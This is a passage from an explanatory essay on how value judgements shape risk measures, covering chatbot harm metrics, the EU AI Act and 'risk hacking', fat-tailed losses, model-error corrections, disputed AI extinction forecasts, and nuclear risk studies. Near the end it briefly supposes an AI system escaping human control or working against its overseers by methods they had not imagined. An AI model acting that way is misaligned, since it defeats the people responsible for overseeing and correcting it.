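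A measure that covers only one kind of harm favours technologies that do harm in many different ways, as the psychologist Fischhoff points out in *Risk*, a guide to disputes over hazardous technology. In *Defining risk*, Fischhoff, Watson and Hope (1984) compared six energy technologies and found that their relative riskiness depended on the definition of risk. They called defining risk a political act, because the people who write the definition decide how much each kind of harm matters.

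Risk measures tend to leave out harms that nobody can count. The law professor Kaminski mentions in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. Leaving a harm out of a sum has the same effect as entering it as zero. Among the harms from AI, analysts can count car crashes and wrong doses of medicine more easily than losses of privacy or dignity.

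Analysts have to decide whether a risk measure should count fear as a harm. Fischhoff notes that people who worry about a hazard lose time and energy, and that the stress can damage their health even if the accident never happens. Leaving fear out ignores this suffering. But if analysts include it, a panic will raise the measured risk of a harmless technology, while one whose dangers nobody has noticed will look safer than it should.

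Analysts also choose which options to compare. The US National Academies describe how analysts in the 1970s compared coal with nuclear power without considering slower growth in energy demand. Even accurate figures for coal and nuclear power could not have shown how either compared with using less of both.

### Tons or miners

Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by accidental deaths per employee. The two measures moved in opposite directions because each miner was producing more coal. *Science, Values, and Risk* (Kunreuther and Slovic 1997) takes this example from the risk analysts Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch.

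Suppose 1,000 miners dig a million tons of coal a year and two of them die. After the company buys better machines, 400 miners dig the same amount and one dies. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 2 to 1, but deaths per 1,000 miners have risen from 2 to 2.5. A government that needs a certain amount of coal may prefer the first measure, and a union leader may prefer the second.

Measuring harm in years of life lost involves another value judgement, because it gives more weight to saving the young. If a disease kills ten people who would each have lived 12 more years, and an accident kills three who would each have lived 60 more, the disease causes more deaths but the accident causes the loss of more years of life (180 against 120). Tengs and her colleagues made this choice when they compared safety measures by cost per year of life saved.

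Both figures for the coal mines are true, and someone who miscounts the deaths has made a mistake whatever their values. Values come in when people choose which true figure should guide the decision. Kunreuther and Slovic conclude that there is no such thing as "real risk" or "objective risk", which goes too far if it means that any figure is as good as another.

### Per chat or per year

Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a seemingly negligible one-in-ten-million chance of seriously harming the user. If people have a billion conversations with it every year, the expected number of harms is 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 100 a year. If each user has 500 conversations a year, there are two million users, and each faces a 1 in 20,000 chance of serious harm per year.

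A company could make the risk look even smaller by reporting it per message. If a conversation has ten messages, the chance per message is about one in 100 million, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it is, but does not specify the event whose probability matters. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that the assessed risk can depend heavily on which event is chosen. A single social media post might affect a user's mental health only slightly, so an assessor who judges posts one at a time will find a low risk, while one who adds up a year of posts may find a high risk.

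### One death a year or 10,000 at once

By expected loss, one certain death a year counts the same as a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing 10,000 people, which is the kind of equivalence that Kaplan and Garrick objected to. An analyst who thinks large disasters are worse than their share of the average can raise the death toll to some power before multiplying it by the probability:

| Power | One certain death | 1-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths |
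|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 |

Squaring the toll makes the possible disaster 10,000 times as bad as the steady loss. This choice is separate from the curvature of utility in Jones's models, which concerned the value of extra consumption.

Kunreuther and Slovic ask whether 50 deaths in separate car accidents are equivalent to 50 deaths in one plane crash. Each victim loses as much in either case, which is a reason to count the two equally. But a disaster that kills much of a town also kills the people who would have treated the injured and rebuilt the houses, so the total harm can grow faster than the number of deaths.

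Squaring the toll expresses that concern very strongly. A regulator who does so would rather let 99 people die every year than accept the 1-in-10,000 annual chance of 10,000 deaths, because 99² is 9,801, just under the expected squared toll of 10,000 (10,000²/10,000). Over 10,000 years, that policy would let 990,000 people die to avoid an average of 10,000 deaths. Few people who say that catastrophes deserve extra weight would go that far, but those who square the toll may not notice what it implies until someone works out an example.

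### When the tests find nothing

Suppose the company tries its chatbot in a million test conversations and none of them causes serious harm. An analyst can turn this result into at least three estimates of the harm from a billion conversations:

| Method | Estimated chance per conversation | Expected harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Use the observed rate | 0 | 0 |
| Start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, then update on the tests | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
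| Use the upper end of the range (95 percent confidence) | 3 in a million | 3,000 |

If the true chance is one in ten million, as before, the real toll will be 100 a year, and a test of this size will find no harm about 90 percent of the time. When it finds none, the observed rate is far too low and the other estimates are far too high. Statistics can supply the range of estimates but can't determine which end to use. Gasiola and colleagues explain that the upper end suits an analyst who wants to err on the side of caution, while the lower end suits one who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation.

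The choice also changes companies' incentives. If the company runs only 1,000 test conversations and finds no harm, the observed rate is still zero, but the upper end of the range rises to 3 in 1,000, or three million harms a year. A regulator who uses the upper end therefore gives companies a reason to test more, while one who accepts the observed rate gives them a reason to test as little as possible.

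### Where the limit goes

The chatbot exposes each user to a 1 in 20,000 chance of harm per year and causes 100 harms a year. A hypothetical specialised product with only 100 users, each facing a 1 in 5,000 chance per year, would harm someone about once in 50 years.

A law that forbids any product that exposes a user to a yearly chance of harm above 1 in 10,000 would allow the chatbot and ban the specialised product. A law that allows each product at most ten expected harms a year would do the reverse. A limit on individual risk ensures that nobody bears excessive danger for everyone else's convenience. A limit on total harm prevents more harm when products have many users, but it can leave a few people at high risk.

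A regulator could apply both limits and forbid both products. But someone must still choose the figures of 1 in 10,000 and ten, which requires comparing the harm with the products' value to their users.

### Severity and combination in the AI Act

The AI Act covers harms to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, which makes severity especially hard to measure. In its impact assessment for the law, the European Commission said it could not put a monetary value on the effects on fundamental rights. Courts nevertheless sometimes award money for violations. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission itself to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. The harm of doing the same to a million people could be more than €400 million, since surveillance on that scale might also make people afraid to speak freely.

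Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity when they have no common unit. Courts already do something similar when they decide that one right outweighs another. But an analyst who multiplies severity by probability also needs to know how far apart the ranks are. Suppose one system has a 1 percent chance of a "very high" harm and another has a 50 percent chance of a "low" one. If the four ranks from low to very high count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the scores are 0.04 and 0.5, and the second system is riskier. If they count as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the scores are 10 and 0.5, and the first is riskier.

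The Act's word "combination" allows several methods. The simplest is expected loss. A regulator could also consider severity first, by setting a minimum severity and investigating the probability of harm only for systems above it. A regulator who started with probability would discard systems that rarely cause harm, including some that could cause a catastrophe.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach. It bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, regardless of how likely any particular harm is. It also lists uses as high-risk based on how serious their effects could be, and only then lets a company argue that its own system poses no significant risk. A system's purpose also matters. For example, employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues therefore see the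 Act as balancing a system's risk, the benefits of its purpose, and the effects and costs of regulating it.

This interpretation explains the bans better than expected loss does, but it is not official, and the Commission has not published a method for calculating risk under the Act. The severity-first approach also depends on what counts as a single event. If a regulator judges social media posts one at a time, each will fall below the minimum severity, and the regulator will not consider how many posts people see.

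### Risk hacking

Companies often assess their own systems, and a lower risk class means fewer obligations. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this invites "risk hacking", in which a company picks the interpretation that gives the most convenient result. Without falsifying anything, the maker of the chatbot could report the chance of harm per message, run a short test, and use the observed rate of zero. Each of these steps has a respectable precedent.

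Gasiola and colleagues describe an incentive but do not count how often companies act on it. The incentive is real, and it resembles the one Kaplan saw in a limit on prediction error. Regulators could reduce it by choosing the event and the end of the range themselves. Gasiola and colleagues prefer to require estimates under several interpretations, because no single interpretation suits every system. A company could still game this requirement if it were allowed to choose the interpretations.

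### How sure is sure enough

Values may also enter before anyone chooses a unit or a limit, when a scientist decides that a claim has enough evidence behind it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a claim completely certain, so scientists must decide how much is enough. He said that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should need stronger evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

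Let *p* be the probability that an AI system is safe, *M* the cost of clearing it if it is dangerous, and *F* the cost of holding it back if it is safe. Clearing it has the lower expected cost if

(1 − *p*) × *M* < *p* × *F*, or *p* > *M* / (*M* + *F*)

If *M* is $90 million and *F* is $10 million, an assessor should call the system "safe" only if it is at least 90 percent likely to be safe. If *M* is $990 million and *F* stays the same, the threshold is 99 percent. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that the system is safe should therefore call it "safe" in the first case but not in the second, although the evidence is the same.

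Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject claims. They can instead report how probable a claim is, say 95 percent, and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. The same batch of vaccine might be intended for children or for animals, and a scientist who simply declares it safe cannot take account of both uses, while a probability is useful for either.

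Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report a probability of 95 percent, a scientist must accept that 95 is the right figure, and could be wrong about that too. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), added that scientists make such choices long before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examined slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Classifying borderline cases as tumours makes it less likely that a dangerous chemical will escape regulation, but more likely that a harmless one will be regulated.

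Study design involves the same trade-off. Fischhoff observes that researchers who test many chemicals on small samples miss more of the dangerous ones. Suppose a chemical gives 5 percent of rats a tumour they would not otherwise get. A test on 50 rats has a 92 percent chance of producing at least one such tumour, and a test on ten rats has a 40 percent chance. A laboratory with 500 rats can test ten chemicals on 50 rats each, or 50 chemicals on ten rats each.

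Jeffrey's advice is still good where scientists can follow it. An assessor who reports a 95 percent probability that a system is safe, instead of declaring it safe, leaves the largest value judgement to someone else. But no scientist can attach a probability to every slide and every choice of sample, so some smaller value judgements will still affect the figure. A government that wants to know what they were has to ask how the scientists handled borderline cases.

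### Who decides what is acceptable

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk system must reduce the risks until it can judge the remaining risks acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examines the drafts of this rule. The Commission first proposed that companies reduce risks "as far as possible", but the final law dropped that phrase. The Commission had already applied it to medical devices, where it said that companies could not take economic considerations into account.

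A company can always add one more safeguard, so it has to decide where to stop, and few companies ignore costs when they do. A rule that seemed to leave no room for value judgements encouraged makers of medical devices to hide them. Some consultants advised these companies to put their cost-benefit analysis in a separate document.

The Act leaves many details to European standards organisations. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that these bodies have the authority or expertise to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, because most of their members come from industry and few have experience with human rights. Good industry practice is no more reliable a guide. In 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it would accept, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that it did so because of competition from OpenAI.

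Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest requiring companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard familiar to safety engineers. A company could then reject a safeguard only if its cost were grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million and prevents an expected loss of $1 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a regulator who considers any cost below ten times the expected loss proportionate would require it. The factor of ten is also a value judgement, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino want public regulators to guide such judgements, with advice from the people the AI systems affect.

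Kaminski writes that when specialists make these decisions alone, they can present policy decisions as technical ones, a practice the law professor Wendy Wagner named the "science charade." In one of Kaminski's examples, American regulators used animal studies to set how much of a substance people could safely eat, and settled on a safety factor of 100. If a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram was harmless to rats, people could have 0.1. The regulators chose the factor by deciding how cautious to be, though it looked like a scientific result.

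In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic concludes from cases like these that defining risk is "an exercise in power", because the definition determines which option looks safest. If the fears that Kahan and his colleagues studied partly express people's values, the public has a claim to be heard on how risk is defined as well as on the result.

Kunreuther and Slovic recommend negotiating the definition of risk with the people at risk. Their main example is waste disposal in the United States, where local opposition had stopped most new facilities. In California, companies cancelled or postponed 28 of 34 proposed solid-waste incinerators during the 1980s. They favour letting a community investigate a proposed site, bargain over the terms and refuse, and they report that this approach has helped in a number of cases. It would be harder to apply to AI because a general-purpose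 model may affect people all over the world, who cannot each have a veto, whereas a waste site has neighbours who can negotiate.

### What a formula exposes

An official who calls a chatbot "acceptably safe" without using a formula has still chosen which harms to count, whether to consider one conversation or a year of them, and how much risk to accept. Fischhoff makes this point about the value of life, which people set implicitly through their decisions. If an official rejects a $5 million safeguard that would save one life, solely because of its cost, the official has valued that life at less than $5 million.

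The best argument for numbers is that other people can find the choices in a formula and change them. Suppose a minister prefers a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths a year to three certain deaths. Critics can calculate that this makes sense only if the exponent applied to the death toll is below about 1.14. The two sides can then argue about whether a large disaster deserves more weight than that. If the minister had only called the choice "prudent", critics would have found it much harder to identify the value judgment and dispute it.

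Kunreuther and Slovic agree that technical analysis makes decisions better informed, more consistent and more accountable. They also warn that more analysis will not resolve a conflict over values, and may worsen the conflict if people distrust the analysts. Wagner found that people without training often cannot tell which parts of a calculation are science and which are policy.

The wording of a correct figure can influence people's choices. In an experiment that Kunreuther and Slovic describe, people imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Radiation was chosen by 18 percent of those who saw the statistics as chances of surviving and 44 percent of those who saw the same statistics as chances of dying. The effect was as strong among doctors as among other people.

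These are reasons to publish the calculation along with the score, and to let outsiders repeat it with other values. For the chatbot, a regulator could publish the expected harm per conversation, per user and per year, each with both ends of its range. If the chatbot met every seriously proposed limit, nobody would need to agree on which limit was right. With 100 expected harms among two million users, it would meet the limit on individual risk but exceed the limit on total harm, and legislators would have to decide which matters more.

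## Rare disasters and errors in the risk model

If a regulator estimates that a chatbot seriously harms 100 users a year, the regulator can use the next year's records to check whether the estimate was roughly right. No similar records exist for checking the estimated chance that AI kills a million people, because that has never happened. Risk estimates are therefore least reliable for the worst disasters.

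### What a clean record proves

Suppose a disaster has the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record becomes surprising when this chance falls below 5 percent, which gives an upper limit for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is why the million harmless test conversations gave a limit of 3 in a million. After 100 clean trials, the limit is about 3 percent.

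The approximation is too rough when there are only a few trials, but the exact equation still works. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago, and no AI disaster has killed a million people since. If each year counts as a trial, the yearly chance could still be as high as 53 percent. Almost everyone thinks it is lower, but they need evidence other than this record to support that. The four years also weren't equivalent trials, because the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022.

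Researchers can sometimes learn about a rare disaster from smaller events of the same kind. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Thousands of small impacts show how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger, and researchers extend the trend to sizes nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because small and large impacts obey the same physics, but a chatbot that gives bad advice may have much less in common with an AI system that escapes human control.

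### How fast the probabilities fall

Any such extension depends on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. Suppose losses of at least $1 billion occur in one year out of ten. The chance of a larger loss could then fall in any of these ways:

| Loss of at least | Tenfold fall for each extra $1 billion | Hundredfold fall for each tenfold larger loss | Tenfold fall for each tenfold larger loss |
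|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The tail of a probability distribution is its extreme end. A tail is fat if the probability falls more slowly than exponentially, as it does in the last two columns.

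If the chance of exceeding a given loss falls a hundredfold each time the loss grows tenfold, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add $180 million to the expected loss per year, losses between $10 billion and $100 billion add $18 million, and the total approaches $200 million. If the chance falls only tenfold, each of these ranges adds $230 million, and the total keeps growing as the analyst includes rarer disasters, without limit unless there is a maximum possible loss.

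The record of past losses is weak evidence about which fat tail is correct. A century without a $10 billion loss has a 90 percent chance under the hundredfold fall and a 37 percent chance under the tenfold fall, so it would be unsurprising under either.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that ignorance can itself make a tail fat. His result, known as the dismal theorem, rests on three main assumptions:

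- An additional unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. This is true of the curves Jones used to weigh growth against extinction.
- Nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary, and people have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations.
- Nothing they know beforehand puts an upper limit on the spread.

Under these assumptions, the expected value of one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. A society that followed the calculation would give up any amount of consumption today to secure it.

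If people knew the spread, and the logarithm of future consumption followed the usual bell curve, the probability of near-total ruin would fall fast enough to keep the expected value finite. When they have to estimate the spread, they must allow for the possibility that it is larger than their data suggest, and averaging over the possible spreads produces a fat tail. Suppose the curvature γ is 2 and people have about ten observations. Far out in the tail, the likelihood then falls roughly a thousandfold each time the logarithm of consumption doubles:

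| Consumption left, as a share of today's | Likelihood, relative to the first row | Value of an extra unit (today = 1) | Likelihood × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/10,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 100 million | 100 |
| 1/100,000,000 | 1/1,000,000,000 | 10¹⁶ | 10 million |

The product falls at first, then grows without end. More observations delay the rise, but no finite number of them prevents it.

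Weitzman's example was climate change. He put the chance that the world eventually warms by more than 10°C at about 5 percent and by more than 20°C at about 1 percent, and called these figures unbelievably crude. He argued that, other things equal, this uncertainty makes a small probability more important, because it fattens the tail of the distribution. Many people would instead ignore a small probability that is so uncertain.

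He limited the value of saving civilisation so that he would get a finite answer, rather than conclude that societies should pay everything they have. Agencies similarly put a value on preventing a death. His answer depends heavily on the limit, which nobody knows how to set.

The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem's conditions rarely hold. He also pointed out, in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), that the first assumption has absurd consequences. Society would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A finite limit on how bad ruin can be avoids this.

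Nordhaus also argued that the theorem requires a tail that is fat relative to people's aversion to risk. In his simplified version, it holds only if γ is at least 1 more than the tail's exponent. In the table of losses, the exponent is 2 for the hundredfold fall and 1 for the tenfold fall. To estimate the exponent, he collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for all falls of at least 15 percent and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. With an exponent of 3, γ would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than people's choices normally suggest.

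This is good evidence against the theorem for ordinary economic collapses. It is weaker for the worst ones, because the estimate of 2.4 has a margin of 0.75 either way and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. The countries in the data could also trade with a still-functioning world, which victims of a global catastrophe could not.

Nordhaus offered a practical test that doesn't require settling the debate over the theorem. Suppose a building code is based on earthquakes that occur at least once a century and requires houses to be 100 metres from a fault. The planners can repeat the calculation, including rarer and rarer earthquakes each time. If the distance stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the tail of very rare earthquakes. If it rises to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the policy depends on the tail, and they can't trust any calculation that excludes earthquakes beyond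 a chosen rarity.

He found no proof that climate change is a case of the second kind, but named "robotic enslavement" among the events that deserve attention for this reason. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to their particular formulation.

### When the calculation is wrong

Even a calculation that covers the whole tail may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

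*P*(X) = *P*(X | A) × *P*(A) + *P*(X | not A) × *P*(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The chance that its argument has a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's figure had been 10 percent, the same correction would have barely changed it.

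If anything, one in 1,000 is too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get the dose wrong in about 1 or 2 percent of cases, even though lives depend on getting it right.

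A report can have correct arithmetic and still be wrong because its model leaves something out. Before an American nuclear test in 1954, physicists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because their model omitted a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin mistakenly calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within.

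Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from a collider in New York State at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 0.3 percent, far larger than the estimated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

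Five years after the New York collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety analysis. The analysis had relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. But people can only observe this on a planet that has survived, so they would observe it even if most planets like theirs had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not mean that the collider was more dangerous than it had seemed.

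The result here depends heavily on *P*(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. This is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. Their figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, and the correction would disappear if the value were one in a billion.

They consider the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also accept that their argument may be wrong. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that people should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion figure rises to about one in ten million.

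Independent arguments help most. Suppose a second argument for safety also has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, independent of any flaw in the first. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. If the risk when both are flawed is still one in 1,000, the total risk drops from one in a million to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues also suggest that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team attack the safety argument while another defends it. A developer who claims that a new AI model is almost certainly harmless could use all these methods. But two safety arguments are not independent if both assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

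### The dispute over extinction probabilities

No model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that anyone who takes model error seriously will end up guessing. They think forecasts of human extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide public policy, though they don't object to them as an academic exercise.

Car insurers can defend their estimates of accident risk with records of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared human extinction from AI with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. No one has a theory of AI that could be used to calculate these probabilities either, as physics can be used to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact.

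Forecasters therefore rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
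| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more if they had to choose, because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. But the two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's questions settled by mid-2025, so those results don't support this preference.

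Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't be used to tell which forecasters exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

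The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and the average difference there is tiny. Luck on the other questions hides it. The large numbers also assume that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their luck would cancel out wherever they agreed, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score.

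A test made up only of very unlikely events would need far fewer events. Suppose someone assigns a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and by the 3/*n* rule 1 percent then looks too high. Testers can therefore detect a habit of overestimating the chance of rare events if they can find enough such events to test. They couldn't show that the same person overestimates the risk of extinction, because extinction is unlike anything on the test.

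Underestimates of risk are easier to penalize than overestimates. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages uncertain forecasters to choose the high end of their range. They add that people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

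They leave out the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that those who want to restrict people's freedom have the burden of proof. A government does owe people reasons when it restricts their freedom, but this principle is about who has to justify a policy. It has no bearing on whether 3 percent is too high or too low.

### What to do without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented on their essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and unreliable estimates don't justify inaction any more than they justify action. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked that these policies also do good if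 the risk is high.

Their criticism applies equally to low and high estimates. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million has no more past cases to draw on than someone who puts it at 50 percent. An official who calls the risk "negligible" is also making an estimate. Model error affects both extremes too. Suppose an argument implies a 99.9 percent chance of extinction, but there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 20 percent. The overall risk is then about 92 percent, so doubt about the argument lowers the estimate.

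*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough and disputed probabilities because people often have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options. The usual worry is that a large enough imagined disaster could then justify any precaution, however improbable the disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This won't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that those probabilities deserve any trust.

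Even a wide range of estimates can settle some decisions. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the extinction risk, and people value avoiding a death at $10 million, as American agencies do. Ignoring the fact that the risk is spread over decades, the most it would be worth paying per person is:

| Estimated risk of extinction | Reduction in risk | Worth paying per person |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 percentage points | $30,000 |
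| 0.38% | 0.038 percentage points | $3,800 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | $1 |

If the measure cost $1,000 per person, it would be worthwhile at both tournament medians, so the two groups would need to settle their disagreement only if the cost were higher, such as $10,000. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million would reject the measure at either price. The table also assumes that the measure works, which may be as hard to establish as the size of the risk.

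Researchers can also study how a catastrophe might happen without estimating its probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover. They give no probability of extinction and insist that each step needs its own evidence. For example, proof that AI could cause a financial collapse would not show that it could kill everyone, since people live in many places and some might adapt. A government can't use this approach to decide how much to spend, but it can use it to identify which step a particular safeguard would block.

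### Harms nobody has imagined

All these estimates concern disasters that somebody has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Analysts can't give a probability to an event they have never thought of, so their totals leave it out. As a remedy, the paper proposes imagining more disasters, systematically and in detail.

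American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. A government programme sends them a description of a hypothetical attack and asks what it would cost them. One scenario is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and it specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write such scenarios about AI. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how often each event might occur and how much damage it would do. An agency would add the results to the losses from events that have already happened, publish the total and commission the next scenario.

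Suppose the underwriters give one scenario a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and a loss of $400 billion. The scenario adds $2 billion a year to the expected loss. If analysts who don't use the procedure think of the scenario only a quarter of the time, their estimates will be $1.5 billion a year too low on average.

The writers and underwriters are separate groups because the writers' job is to be specific, and Yudkowsky's example of travel insurance showed that people pay more to avoid a danger when they hear a more specific description of it. Underwriters who had no part in inventing a story can more easily judge it nearly impossible. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the procedure to calm exaggerated fears as well as expose neglected dangers. They also warn that overly anxious underwriters could lead a regulator to ban something harmless.

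The case for the procedure rests on a mathematical model, and nobody has yet tried the procedure on AI at scale. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which nobody can check for events that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore applies to underwriters as much as to forecasters. The scenario writers may also prefer stories that are dramatic or that resemble past disasters. After hundreds of scenarios, an agency may believe that it has thought of everything.

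A scenario can be useful even when nobody trusts the estimate of its probability. If an attack scenario depends on someone getting into a laboratory unnoticed, the government can check how well laboratories control access. Some scenarios would have to stay secret because criminals could learn from them. Scenarios may also miss a threat, since an AI system working against its overseers might choose a method the overseers had not imagined.

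## Evidence from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers once had to estimate the chance of a meltdown at a large commercial reactor before one had ever happened, much as forecasters now estimate the chance of AI disasters. Several reactors have since melted down, and researchers have tried to measure the harm done by the accidents and by the alarm they caused. Nuclear power therefore provides evidence about both quantitative risk assessment and the effects of fear.

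### From a poll to a calculation

In 1957, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied on a poll of experts to estimate the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

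In 1972 the commission began a study to replace the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study, and about 60 people worked on it over three years. By the time they finished, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over regulating reactors, and it published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its report number, WASH-1400. It was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant, and SaferAI's model of cyberattacks is a distant descendant.

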